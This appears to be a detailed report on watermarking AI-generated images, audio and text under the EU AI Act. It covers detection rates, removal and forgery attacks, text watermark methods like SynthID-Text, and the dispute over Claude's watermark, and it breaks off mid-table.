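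One study tested three image watermarks with 1,000 keys each, a key being the secret message or pattern that the detector looks for. At a promised false-positive rate of 1%, the average over all keys was below 1%, but a provider uses only one key. On the least favourable set of pictures, the false-positive rate was above 1.5% for 11.9% of Stable Signature's keys, 4.3% of the keys for Meta's Video Seal, and 4.8% of the keys for Tree-Ring, which puts its mark in the starting noise. Similar pictures tend to produce similar bits, so an unlucky key can match a whole category of them.

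Setting the threshold with real pictures solved the problem only for similar pictures. When Dao and colleagues calibrated the detectors on everyday photographs and then tested them on other kinds of image, such as chest X-rays and screenshots of web pages, the share of bad keys rose to as much as 40.1% for Tree-Ring. The Lyon start-up could have the same problem with screenshots if its 10,000 unmarked test pictures included none.

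A much stricter threshold reduces false positives. To aim for a false-positive rate of 1%, Dao and colleagues set the theoretical rate at 0.0025%. No key then exceeded 1.5%, and the detectors still found at least 99.9% of marked images. Stricter thresholds reduce detection more when images have been altered. In tests by Abud and colleagues, averaged over 34 kinds of alteration and attack, detection for HiDDeN, an older method with a 30-bit message, fell from 82% at a false-positive rate of 10% to 1% at a rate of one in 100 million. Detection fell much less for methods with longer messages, because a long message can contain many errors and still be very unlikely to match by chance.

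### Ordinary processing

The Code divides ordinary processing into three groups. The first, which includes compression and filters, changes content in place. The second, which includes cropping, rotation and changes of speed, moves its parts. The third takes content out of digital form and back, for example by printing and scanning a picture, playing and recording a sound, or filming a screen.

Google's tests cover the first two groups well. Gowal and colleagues applied 30 common alterations to 10,000 photographs, with detectors set to a false-positive rate of 0.1%. They tested SynthID-O, a version for partner companies, against published methods, including Meta's Watermark Anything and Video Seal. The table gives the share of marks found when each alteration was at its most severe:

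| Alteration | SynthID-O | Watermark Anything | Video Seal 1.0 | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of quality, such as compression | >99% | >99% | >99% | 100% |
| Spatial changes, such as cropping and rotation | >99% | 76% | 52% | 15–16% |
| Several changes combined | 98% | 56% | 31% | 27–28% |
| Average over all groups | >99% | 83% | 77% | 67% |

Compression is nearly a solved problem in these results, but only the better methods withstand cropping and rotation. Abud and colleagues, who had no stake in SynthID, found the same pattern when they tested 32 published methods on 1,000 pictures from each of two collections, at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Many recent watermarks survived moderate compression, blur and small crops, but many otherwise robust ones failed after a 30-degree rotation. A decoder that searches for the pattern in a certain position can't find it in a rotated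 picture unless the developers have built in a way to realign it.

SynthID-O's results are impressive, but Google tested its own product, and only on photographs. Gowal and colleagues write that logos, sparse drawings and nearly uniform pictures are harder to mark, and that a provider can decide not to mark some of them. The Code exempts very short text from watermarking but not plain pictures, so a signatory that skips its two-colour logos would need to argue that marking them isn't technically feasible.

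The cropping results also show why detection rates should be reported with a false-positive rate. Stable Signature detected its watermark in 84% of pictures after a crop that kept only 10% of the image, and in 65% after a combination of cropping, brightening and compression. These rates are lower than Google's, but Fernandez and colleagues calculated them for a false-positive rate of one in a billion.

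For sound, the result depends on the type of compression. Juvela tested 1,000 speech clips of up to ten seconds at a false-positive rate of 1%. The tests included neural codecs, which compress speech with a neural network and then rebuild it. Juvela also trained a new watermark to survive two of them, Mimi and SNAC:

| Alteration | AudioSeal | New watermark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96.8% |
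| MP3 at 32 kbit/s | 100% | 87.2% |
| Background noise | 99.9% | 88.5% |
| Reverberation | 81.7% | 25.4% |
| EnCodec at 6 kbit/s | 62.7% | 97.9% |
| SNAC | 1.0% | 80.0% |
| NanoCodec | 0.9% | 77.2% |

Two of these codecs erased AudioSeal's mark completely, since finding 1% of the marks is no better than guessing when the false-positive rate is 1%. Passing audio through a codec repeatedly also damages the mark. In *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026), AudioSeal's detection rate was 11.2% after four passes through EnCodec at 24 kbit/s, while a watermark designed to withstand such codecs was still detected 89.3% of the time.

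A neural codec could count as either ordinary compression or regeneration by another model, which the Code lists among the attacks. It rebuilds the voice much as a generator would, but someone may use it only to save bandwidth. If neural codecs become common in calls and messaging apps, ordinary use will remove AudioSeal's marks.

Re-recording has the weakest evidence of the three groups. Adding reverberation imitates the echo of a room but not the loudspeaker or the microphone, so AudioSeal's 81.7% is probably optimistic for speech played aloud and recorded. An older watermark, WavMark, survived reverberation in every clip but failed against most neural codecs. For pictures, Abud and colleagues note that the developers of StegaStamp trained it to survive printing and photographing. StegaStamp left the most visible traces in Google's study with human raters.

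Gowal et al., Abud et al. and Dao et al. all tested Video Seal on still images, so their figures don't cover video compression. Video compression saves space partly by storing only the differences between frames, so it may affect a watermark differently from JPEG.

### Deliberate removal

Regeneration, in which another AI model redraws the picture, was among the most destructive attacks that Abud and colleagues tested. It brought detection close to zero for the vast majority of watermarks added to finished pictures. Gaussian Shading and MaXsive, which both put the mark in the starting noise, held up much better, probably because that noise shapes the whole picture and part of the signal remains when a model redraws the details.

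A watermark such as Gaussian Shading can withstand general-purpose regeneration and still fail against an attacker who knows what kind of mark it is. *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (2026) reports that an attack aimed specifically at such marks defeated Gaussian Shading and three similar methods. The paper measures detection by the probability that a marked picture scores higher than an unmarked one, where 50% means guessing. After the attack, the figure was below 10%, so marked pictures usually scored lower than unmarked ones.

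There is much less outside evidence on SynthID. *MarkNull* (2026), which proposes new removal attacks, reports severe failures of Google's deployed watermark, but on only 20 pictures. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and aim to make attacks on their system too expensive to carry out at scale. Keeping the encoder and decoder private helps, because an attacker who has the software can test as many attempts as they like. Article 50(2) makes this secrecy harder to maintain, since people must be able to check content. The Code encourages signatories to limit how fast users can send requests to a detector.

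A new watermark can also erase an old one, even when nobody is trying to remove it. If someone edits a marked picture with another company's AI tool, that tool usually has to add its own mark. Abud and colleagues put 26 watermarks on top of one another and found that most survived fairly well under a mark made with a different method. But applying the same method twice usually erased the first message unless the method used separate keys. Two providers that buy the same marking tool could therefore overwrite each other's marks. The picture would still be identifiable as AI-generated, but only the second provider's message would remain.

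The Code's measure of resistance to attacks doesn't work well for removal. Signatories must assess whether their solution can detect tampering with a mark. After a successful removal no mark is left, and the detector reports the same result as for an ordinary photograph. A provider that wants to know how easily its watermark can be removed has to count how often the detector misses marks that were embedded.

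### Forgery

The Code's list of attacks also includes copying a mark onto genuine content, for example to discredit a photograph of police violence. A mark that survives editing may help the forger, because it is also hard to remove from the genuine photograph.

The published forgery rates for marks in the starting noise are high. *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* reports that forged pictures scored above unmarked ones almost every time, although the attacker had seen only one marked picture. *Reject and Report* (2026) tested PRC, another watermark of this type, against two kinds of forgery. Without a defence, the detector accepted 75% to 99% of the forged pictures as marked. With a defence called SemBind, it accepted 1% to 17% and still recognised every genuinely marked picture. Both papers propose defences, so the researchers have an interest in showing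 that existing marks are weak, but the size of the improvement suggests that providers can reduce forgery.

SynthID's developers trained the encoder to make each mark depend on its picture, so that a mark copied to another picture is less likely to work. They also suggest storing a fingerprint of each generated picture. The detector would then report a match only if a picture had both the right message and a fingerprint in the provider's records. A photograph with a forged mark would fail the fingerprint check. Fingerprinting is optional under the Code, but a provider worried about forgery has good reason to use it.

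Gowal and colleagues point out that a provider can improve its decoder at any time but can't change the marks on pictures that have already spread. If a watermark turns out to be easy to copy, the provider has to keep recognising it for as long as it wants to detect its older pictures.

### Why no watermark is impossible to remove

The attacks so far defeat particular watermarks, but Zhang and colleagues proved in 2024 that, under certain assumptions, no design can stop every attack. Delbianco and colleagues explain that the proof concerns an attacker with limited computing power and two tools. One judges whether a changed version of the content is still as good as the original. The other makes random changes that often preserve quality. With suitable tools of this kind, the attacker can remove any watermark without making the content worse.

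The idea behind the proof is that an attacker who can move freely among equally good pictures will eventually reach one with little connection to the marked original. However sophisticated the watermark is, a detector that rarely flags unmarked pictures can't flag this one, because it would then have to flag many others like it.

It has become fairly realistic to assume that an attacker can judge an image's quality and produce endless variations of it. People can judge quality themselves or have AI models do it automatically, and image generators can produce the variations. Regeneration attacks show that a rough tool for producing variations already exists.

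The meaning of "as good as the original" is more open to dispute. If an attacker wants any convincing picture of a flooded street, a very different one will do. If the deception depends on one particular street, face and number plate, the attacker can't change much, and the proof is less of a threat to the watermark. The proof also doesn't establish what resources an attack takes in practice, and it doesn't cover forgery. Delbianco and colleagues stress that the theorem doesn't make every deployed watermark useless.

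Article 50(2) requires robustness only "as far as this is technically feasible", so the theorem and the law don't conflict. An authority can't reasonably demand a mark that nobody could remove. But a provider can't use the theorem to excuse a watermark that disappears when someone crops a picture, because cropping isn't the kind of attack the proof describes, and SynthID-O shows that a mark can survive it. Between these two cases, feasibility depends on how well other watermarks withstand the same attack. A provider whose mark fails against simple regeneration may have to explain why it didn't use a more robust method. It could have a good reason, such as the resources needed for detection or the risk of forgery.

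## How is a watermark put into text?

Software usually watermarks text by influencing the choice of words while the model is writing. A picture can be watermarked with pixel changes too small to notice, but readers would see a changed letter as a spelling mistake.

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one token at random, weighted by those probabilities. After "The storm has passed, but the street is still", the probabilities might be 60% for "flooded", 25% for "closed", 10% for "dark" and 5% for "empty". A provider can mark the text by changing these probabilities or by controlling the random draw.

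### Favoured lists

The best-known method changes the probabilities. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, describes how it works:

1. The software combines a secret key with the last few tokens and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a favoured list and an unfavoured one.
2. It raises the model's score for every favoured token by a fixed amount.
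3. It turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token as usual.
4. It makes new lists for the next token.

The bias is mild enough that the model can still use an unfavoured token when the sentence needs it. Adding 1 to a favoured token's score multiplies its odds against an unfavoured one by about 2.7. When two tokens are equally likely and only one is favoured, its probability rises from 50% to 73%.

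The detector doesn't need the model. It needs the key and the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. It rebuilds the lists, counts the favoured tokens and calculates

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens, g is the number of favoured tokens, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the favoured list. In unmarked text, about γT tokens are favoured by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance deviation from γT, so z measures how unusual g would be in unmarked text.

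With γ = 0.5 and 60% favoured tokens, the result depends heavily on length. The last column uses the bell-curve approximation:

| Tokens | Favoured tokens | z | Chance that unmarked text scores this high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 2.8 | About 2 in 1,000 |
| 400 | 240 | 4.0 | About 3 in 100,000 |
| 800 | 480 | 5.7 | About 8 in a billion |

With a stronger bias, the detector needs less text to give a clear result. In Puccetti's example, 72 of 100 tokens in a marked passage are favoured, so z is 4.4, above the detector's threshold of 4. An unmarked passage from the same prompt has 51 favoured tokens out of 91, so its z is about 1.2.

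The formula treats every token as a separate coin flip. A text that repeats one slogan twenty times repeats the results of the same few flips, so it can score high by chance. A provider should therefore also check its threshold on real unmarked text, as with images.

### Steering only the random draw

Other methods don't change the model's probabilities. The software uses the key and the preceding tokens to calculate random-looking numbers, which replace the random numbers used to draw the next token. *TextSeal2* (2026) defines such a method as distortion-free if the probabilities, averaged over all possible keys, equal the model's own.

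One early version, the Gumbel-max watermark, gives each token a number r between 0 and 1. The software then picks the token with the highest value of r^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. If "flooded" (p = 0.6) gets r = 0.5 and "closed" (p = 0.25) gets r = 0.9, their scores are 0.5^(1/0.6), or about 0.31, and 0.9^(1/0.25), or about 0.66. The software picks "closed" unless "dark" or "empty" has a very high r. Over many keys, however, it picks "flooded" 60% of the time and "closed" 25%, matching the model's probabilities.

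The detector recalculates r for each token in the text. These numbers average 0.5 in unmarked text and more in marked text, because tokens with a high r were more likely to be chosen.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google's SynthID-Text also steers the draw, but through a knockout tournament. Nemecek and colleagues explain that the software first draws several candidate words from the model's probabilities. A likely word can take more than one place, so a small tournament with four places might have "flooded", "closed", "flooded" and "dark".

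The key and the preceding tokens then give each word a value for each round. In this example the values are 0 or 1:

| Word | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| flooded | 0 | 1 |
| closed | 1 | 0 |
| dark | 1 | 1 |

In the first round, "closed" beats one "flooded" and "dark" beats the other. In the second, "dark" beats "closed", so the software writes "dark". If two words have the same value, the software picks one at random.

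With another key, "flooded" could have won. Across all keys, two different words that meet in a match are equally likely to win, so a word's chance of winning the tournament equals the probability the model assigned to it.

The detector recalculates the values for each token and averages them over the text. Unmarked text scores about 0.5. Marked text scores higher because the winner of a round between two different words has the value 1 in 75% of cases, since it has 0 only if both words do. Adding rounds strengthens the signal.

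SynthID-Text has two configurations. The non-distortionary one works like the example and leaves the probabilities of a single answer unchanged on average. The distortionary one changes them, much as a favoured list does, to make the signal stronger. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) describes the non-distortionary configuration as harder to detect. Google used that configuration in its large live test in Gemini.

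### Less variety in repeated answers

The term "distortion-free" applies only to a single answer. If someone repeats a question and the software uses the same key, the same numbers return, so a person who asks five times for a bakery name may get less varied suggestions than the model would normally give. The problem is most extreme with Gumbel-max, which tends to give identical answers to identical prompts, as *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) points out. Software can reduce the repetition by varying the seed, the starting value for the calculated numbers.

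OpenAI's textGrain has the randomness of favoured lists but leaves average probabilities unchanged. It also sets a budget for how much of the randomness in each choice the watermark may use. A larger budget makes the text easier to detect but less varied. *TextSeal2*, which presents a competing method, acknowledges that textGrain detects more marked text than several other distortion-free methods at the same level of variety, but criticises it for slowing down generation.

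### Why predictable text carries little signal

All these methods need more than one plausible next word. After "The capital of France is", a model may give "Paris" a probability of 99%. If "Paris" is unfavoured and every alternative is favoured, adding 1 to the alternatives' scores raises their combined probability from 1% to only 2.7%. In a four-place tournament, all four candidates are "Paris" 96% of the time, so "Paris" wins whatever its values are.

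Gumbel-max has the same limit. For a chosen token with probability p, the average of r is 1/(1 + p). That is 0.91 for a token with a probability of 10%, 0.67 at 50%, and 0.503 at 99%, compared with 0.5 in unmarked text. Detecting a difference of 0.003 would take a very large number of near-certain tokens.

Source code is hard to watermark because its syntax often determines the next token. Nemecek and colleagues tested the non-distortionary SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For prose, the detector scored a marked text higher than an unmarked one 78% and 82% of the time. For code, the figures were 55% and 57%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark. The programs were also short, which made detection harder. The Commission's legal reasoning for excluding code lacks a practical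 justification, which these results provide.

Researchers are trying to make watermarks easier to detect in predictable text. *TTMark* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) marks pairs of neighbouring tokens instead of single ones. A pair can leave some choice even when one of its tokens is almost certain. In the paper's tests, this improved detection without changing the model's probabilities for the pair.

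### The 200-token line

Bontcheva and colleagues write that the Code sets a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, because many shorter texts can't carry a watermark with even a basic level of reliability.

*The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026), summarising a Euractiv article, reports that Bontcheva gave a different reason after the Code came out. She said that quality suffers only in very short texts and that the drafters had discussed the threshold with major providers. The first draft, *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza nei contenuti generati* (2025), had also identified quality as the problem with marking such texts.

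The two reasons are compatible. To reach z = 4 with γ = 0.5, a text of 800 tokens needs 457 favoured tokens (57%), a text of 200 needs 129 (65%), and a text of 50 needs 40 (80%). A provider could make short texts detectable by favouring some tokens much more strongly, but the writing would be worse.

Detection can still be poor at 200 tokens, the length at which the Code's duty begins. In the prose test by Nemecek and colleagues, the detector found 39% of marked texts of that length at a false-positive rate of 1%. At 400 tokens it found 56% to 59%. The test used fairly small models and a simple detector that only averages the values, so a provider with a trained detector may do better.

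Other results are much better. Puccetti reports that Kuditipudi and colleagues detected their distortion-free watermarks in as few as 35 tokens, even after random edits replaced up to half of the tokens, although the result depended strongly on how predictable the text was. The 200-token threshold is therefore a compromise between very different results, and a provider can't assume that its watermark works at that length without testing it.

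### What survives editing, paraphrase and translation

Correcting a few typos in a long article usually leaves the watermark detectable, although each changed word can also spoil the signal in the next few words, as in the simulation by Delbianco and colleagues. Using the same favoured list throughout the text avoids this but makes the list easier for outsiders to work out.

OpenAI also found in its own tests that editing can weaken its watermark, according to Southern (2026) in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*.

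Paraphrasing removes much more of the signal but often not all of it. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that after people thoroughly rewrote watermarked text, a detector could still find the mark after processing 800 tokens on average, at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. The mark can survive because people tend to keep some of the original phrases when they paraphrase. A rewritten 600-word essay may retain enough of them for detection, but a product review is probably too short.

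That result concerns favoured lists. For SynthID-Text, *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google’s SynthID* (2025) proposes adding a second signal based on meaning, which changes less than wording when someone paraphrases. Across four kinds of attack, the combination raised the average F1 score by 11.1%. F1 falls when a detector misses marks or raises false alarms.

Translation is harder to withstand because it replaces nearly every token. Nemecek and colleagues conclude from earlier research that the watermark doesn't survive it. Yet the Code says a signatory's solution should withstand typical operations, including paraphrasing and "translation cycles" (translation into another language and back), as far as technically feasible. A signatory can hardly meet this expectation for plain text with a watermark based on individual tokens. It may have to argue that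 a more robust method isn't yet feasible, or keep an optional log of its output.

A watermark that survives editing can also be used to deceive. Someone could insert "not" into a chatbot's advice to take a medicine with food, then publish the result. Nearly all the marked tokens would remain, so the detector would attribute the dangerous version to the chatbot. Puccetti calls this a spoofing attack. Signed metadata in a PDF would reveal the change, but the attacker can copy the words into a new file without the metadata.

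### Results across languages

Most tests of text watermarks use English. Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking*, compared six methods in 11 languages. They used three families of open-weight models, and each combination included 500 marked texts of 100 to 200 tokens. The table shows how many marked texts the detector found at a false-positive rate of 1% when models trained to follow instructions answered prompts by native speakers:

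| Model family | SynthID-Text, average | SynthID-Text, worst language | Favoured lists, average | Favoured lists, worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 90.5% | 78.2% | 62.6% | 38.6% |
| Qwen | 94.1% | 79.2% | 68.9% | 51.0% |
| Gemma | 60.2% | 42.2% | 38.9% | 22.2% |

The model mattered at least as much as the language. SynthID-Text's average detection rate was a third lower with Gemma than with Qwen. In the same study, it detected at least 99.7% of marked texts on average when the models hadn't been trained to follow instructions and only had to continue a given sentence. A provider that tests its watermark on such a model could greatly overestimate how well it will work in a chatbot.

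The reason for the drop is unclear. The study attributes it to greater randomness in the chatbots' answers, but more randomness should normally make a watermark easier to embed. The 39% that SynthID-Text reached at 200 tokens in the separate prose test makes the drop harder to explain, since the texts in the language study were no longer than that. The models and settings differed, so neither result predicts what a commercial chatbot would achieve.

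No language came last for every method and model, and English wasn't always the best. The differences tended to follow language families, though six of the eight families had only one language in the study. Detection was also better when the model kept to the language of the prompt. The study covers only five of the EU's official languages (English, Dutch, French, Spanish and Portuguese), so it gives no results for others such as Polish, Greek, Hungarian or Finnish.

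Some poor results come from the threshold rather than the watermark. With Gemma's basic model and a single fixed favoured list, the detector found none of the marked texts when all languages shared one threshold, but found 80% on average when each language had its own. The shared threshold was too high because some of the unmarked texts used to set it were in the wrong language and scored unusually high.

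The XSIR method shows how difficult it is to make a watermark survive translation without weakening detection. It groups words with similar meanings across languages, so that a translated word can stay on the favoured list. But in the instruction-following models, it detected only 4% to 27% of marked texts on average, even before translation. Separate thresholds raised this to between 13% and 30%, which is still too low for dependable use.

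### Marks that carry a message

The published version of SynthID-Text is a zero-bit watermark, which means it carries no message, such as a name or a date. Its detector can indicate that a text probably contains the mark.

A multi-bit watermark carries a message, such as the model's version or an account number. The software can encode the message through its choice of key or favoured list. With four possible keys, for example, each marked text can carry one of four messages. The detector tries all four keys and reports the message whose key fits best. A longer message generally needs more text, and trying more keys makes a false match more likely, as with images.

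A provider could also identify customers without embedding a payload, by giving each customer a different key. A text that matches one law firm's key would then point to that firm, even though it looks no different from any other marked text. Nemecek and colleagues stress that whether a watermark can trace people depends on how the provider manages its keys.

Article 50(2) doesn't require a watermark to carry information such as a model version or an account number, since a provider only has to show that AI generated or manipulated the content. A model version could help a provider find the right detector for old text. An account number would conflict with the Commission's instruction not to process information about the content's creator when marking it.

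### Detectors that judge style

Most AI text detectors that schools use to check essays work without a watermark. They use a classifier trained on human and AI writing, or measure how well a language model can predict the text.

This difference matters to someone accused of using AI. Suppose a student from Portugal writes an essay in simple English without AI. A style-based classifier may flag the essay because its vocabulary is predictable. Nemecek and colleagues cite research in which such classifiers flagged non-native English writers more often. A watermark detector instead checks whether the words match a secret key. The student doesn't know the key, so simple English alone shouldn't make a match more likely if the threshold is well calibrated.

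If the student asks a chatbot to polish her essay, the watermark detector may flag it, even though the ideas and most of the sentences are hers. The mark can show that a model produced some of the words, but not who should count as the essay's author.

A classifier doesn't need the provider's cooperation, so it can examine text from a model that adds no watermark. A watermark detector finds only the marks it has keys for. But a classifier's accuracy depends on how much AI writing differs from human writing, and a user can reduce the difference by asking the model for another style. OpenAI withdrew its own classifier in 2023 because of low accuracy.

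### Text methods and the four legal requirements

*Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (Souverain, November 2025) compared text watermarks with the AI Act's requirements of effectiveness, reliability, robustness and interoperability. It covered methods that act during training, change the finished model's weights, alter the probabilities of the next token, or steer the random draw that picks it. None met all four requirements. Souverain considered interoperability the least developed because researchers had hardly studied it for text. He recommended more work on watermarks built into the model itself.

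Puccetti reached a similar conclusion in the study for the Commission, completed in January 2026. He also examined metadata, logging and style-based detection, and found that each approach came close to meeting individual requirements but none met them all. Robust marks could be forged, and unforgeable ones were easy to remove. No technique could be interoperable without agreements between providers, because even with a better watermark, a reader wouldn't know which company's detector to use.

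Both authors had to define the requirements themselves because the final Guidelines didn't exist yet. Puccetti, for example, counts resistance to forgery as part of reliability, while the Code counts it as part of robustness. This changes which requirement a text mark fails if someone can forge it, but the weakness is the same.

Newer methods such as textGrain and TTMark improve the balance between detection, variety and text quality. They still require a shared way to find the right detector, and published tests haven't shown that they withstand translation. Because free-form text has no signed metadata as a backup, chatbot providers depend heavily on the rule's qualifier "as far as this is technically feasible".

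## Does watermarking make text worse, and can outsiders check?

Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024 without much public reaction, but Anthropic drew protests in August 2026 when it explained how it would mark the output of its Claude models. Anthropic updated a help page on 10 August, according to PPC Land's *Claude text gains invisible watermarks across 5 Anthropic products*. It published a longer explanation, *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), on 14 August.

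### What Anthropic announced

Claude uses a version of Google's SynthID-Text. According to Anthropic, the watermark changes only the source of randomness used to choose words. The company compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The players notice no difference, but someone who knows pi could later recognise the sequence of moves.

Anthropic also says that the watermark has no practical effect on quality, adds no hidden characters, uses no extra tokens and contains nothing that could identify a user, an organisation or a chat. The mark applies worldwide because the company had no durable way to limit it to one region. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text* points out that users cannot turn it off. A detection interface was to follow "soon".

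Older models have since received the watermark too. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the current version of the help page, lists 19 models with text watermarks, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. Six of the older models may not mark text reliably if a developer changes certain settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is. Developers who use these six can therefore avoid the watermark to some extent, even though there is no off switch. The transition period for older systems ended on 2 December, so Anthropic would have to justify this gap as a technical limit.

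Anthropic's detector is in private preview, available to eligible organisations, including regulators, media, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and to some business customers. On 20 November, Stellman (2026) noted in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people can't test for the mark. Anthropic credits a 2022 proposal by Scott Aaronson as the origin of this family of watermarks. Aaronson said he was "disappointed" by the lack of effective public tools, Byrne (2026) reported on 2 December in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*.

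### Worse writing and worse code

The technology writer John Gruber called the watermark an adulteration of text. Keyvan (2026), in *AI text watermarking and quality loss*, quotes him as saying that no tool may "sacrifice an iota of clarity, coherence, meaning, quality" to embed hidden clues. According to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, such critics reason that a model should choose the word that fits best, and that a watermark adds another criterion to that choice.

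This objection holds for favoured lists, which change the model's probabilities. It is weaker against Claude's method as Anthropic describes it, because chatbots already pick words at random and often don't choose the most likely one. But no experiment could fully meet Gruber's standard, because a test can show that an effect is small but not that it is zero.

Uuk reports that two of the Code's chairs, Kalina Bontcheva and Dino Pedreschi, also rejected the criticism. They said that quality suffers only in very short texts, which the Code exempts from watermarking. A Commission spokesperson denied that the rules make output worse. The chairs' answer best fits watermarks that favour a list of words. With methods that leave word probabilities unchanged, short texts mainly make the mark harder to detect.

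Programmers feared that the watermark would break code by replacing a necessary term. Anthropic says it doesn't apply the watermark where only one output is correct, so code generally contains less of it than prose does. Arbitrary choices, such as the wording of comments, can still carry the mark. The company doesn't explain whether its software switches the watermark off below some threshold or whether it has no effect when one token is nearly certain.

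### Hidden tracking

Some users suspected that the watermark secretly identifies them. A provider could do this by giving each customer a different key, and Nemecek and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company could tell whether it used separate keys or a shared one. Users therefore can't verify whether Anthropic tracks them, even if Anthropic wants to prove that it doesn't.

The suspicion is technically plausible. *StealthInk* (2025) argues that detecting AI text isn't enough to prevent misuse, and that watermarks should carry a longer message to trace a text's source. In the EU, embedding account numbers for this purpose would go against the Guidelines.

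Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) raises a related concern about a filmmaker who anonymously sends reporters footage of corporate wrongdoing. Article 50(2) doesn't require a mark on footage straight from a camera, but other records in the file, such as the camera's signed metadata, could still put her anonymity at risk.

### Removal and mistaken accusations

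Some users also complained that the watermark was useless because it was easy to remove, while others complained that nobody could escape it. A GitHub tool advertised as removing the watermark received more than 10,000 stars, or bookmarks, within a week. According to Nemecek and colleagues, nobody had published evidence that the tool worked.

Both complaints are overstated, given how watermarks of this kind hold up under editing and paraphrase. Anthropic says light edits probably won't remove its watermark completely, but a full rewrite will.

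Edwards also describes a more serious objection, that the mark can make people's own writing look AI-generated. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* reports that many users cancelled their subscriptions after the news. CEPA's *AI's Rubberstamp* relates the problem to people who write in English as an additional language. The British Council estimates that they outnumber native speakers by about four to one, and many of them use AI to improve their writing.

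Anthropic concedes that its detector can't distinguish a text that Claude wrote from one that Claude heavily edited. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) adds that a text may trigger the detector even if Claude only proofread or translated it. This is more likely for a translation, where Claude chooses every word, than for a proofread text, which may contain too few of Claude's words for detection. Anthropic marks translations even though the Guidelines exempt them, so a Polish scientist who writes a paper herself and has Claude translate it gets a marked text.

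### Google's test with Gemini users

In the largest test of quality, Google served a watermarked model to some Gemini users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those for the unwatermarked model. It found no statistically significant difference across nearly 20 million responses. In a separate study, human raters who saw watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side also found no difference in quality.

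With so many responses, Google would probably have noticed if the watermark made answers much worse on average. But a thumbs-up is a coarse measure, since a user may well give one to a useful answer with a slightly clumsy sentence. Nemecek and colleagues add that Google ran the test itself and reported only aggregate results. Outsiders can't check whether the watermark did more harm in some languages or kinds of text.

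The test is good evidence that the non-distortionary configuration worked as intended in a real product, but it can't show that a stronger watermark would be harmless. Anthropic says its internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability, but it has published nothing comparable to Google's results.

### An independent experiment

Nobody outside Anthropic can turn off Claude's watermark to compare the results. So when Nemecek and colleagues tested the non-distortionary SynthID-Text on Gemma and Llama in September 2026, they measured quality as well as detection.

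Each model answered 500 open-ended questions three times:

1. with the watermark;
2. without it, but with the same random seed;
3. without it and with a different seed.

Comparing the first two answers shows the effect of the watermark. The second and third differ only in the seed, so comparing them shows how much two ordinary answers vary. The models also worked on 364 programming problems in the same three ways, with ten attempts at each.

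Before the test, Nemecek and colleagues decided which differences would be small enough to count as no real change. For prose, perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to another language model, could change by no more than 5%. An AI judge also compared marked and unmarked answers without knowing which was which, and the marked ones had to win between 45% and 55% of the time. For code, the share of programs that passed their tests could change by no more than five percentage points.

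| Measure | Gemma, watermark | Gemma, new seed | Llama, watermark | Llama, new seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in perplexity | −0.3% | 0.0% | −0.3% | +1.5% |
| Similarity in meaning (1 = identical) | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.927 | 0.928 |
| Change in correct programs | +0.4 points | −0.6 points | −3.1 points | No comparable change |

The watermark affected prose no more than a new random seed did. The judge called most pairs a tie, and the watermarked answers won 50.1% of the time for Gemma and 51.5% for Llama. A judge that finds so few differences might miss nuances that matter to a writer like Gruber, so a test with human readers would be more convincing.

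The results for code are less reassuring than the averages suggest. Gemma solved 61.8% of the problems with the watermark and 61.4% without it, well within the experiment's five-point limit. Llama's success rate fell from 63.8% to 60.7%. The 95% confidence interval for that drop excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The interval also extends slightly past five points, so Llama's code didn't pass by the experiment's own standard. Nemecek and colleagues describe the drop as at most three points, but that is the best estimate, and the true drop could be larger.

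It is also surprising that a non-distortionary watermark lowered correctness at all. This may be because the method leaves probabilities unchanged only on average over many keys, so a particular key can make bad choices more likely in phrases that recur in many programs. Repeating the test with several keys would show whether Llama's drop in correctness came from the key used or whether the watermark generally harms its code.

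Detection was a bigger problem than quality. The detector found only 39% of marked prose texts at 200 tokens. It did little better than guessing on code, where fewer than 1% of Gemma's programs reached that length. Nemecek and colleagues conclude that the main drawback of watermarking code is weak detection for the provider rather than lower quality for the user. The Guidelines exclude code, so weak detection there doesn't put the provider in breach.

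The experiment can't show how Claude or Gemini behaves, because it used small models, a simple detector and only English prompts. Anthropic also hasn't disclosed how strong its watermark is, whether the watermark switches off for predictable text or how the company has set its detector.

### What would settle each claim

Much of the August dispute arose because people treated evidence about the general method as evidence about Claude. Nemecek and colleagues sort the claims by what is needed to settle them. Some claims can be settled with only public tools, others require access that the company controls, and the tracking question requires an independent audit.

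| Disputed claim | What would settle it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
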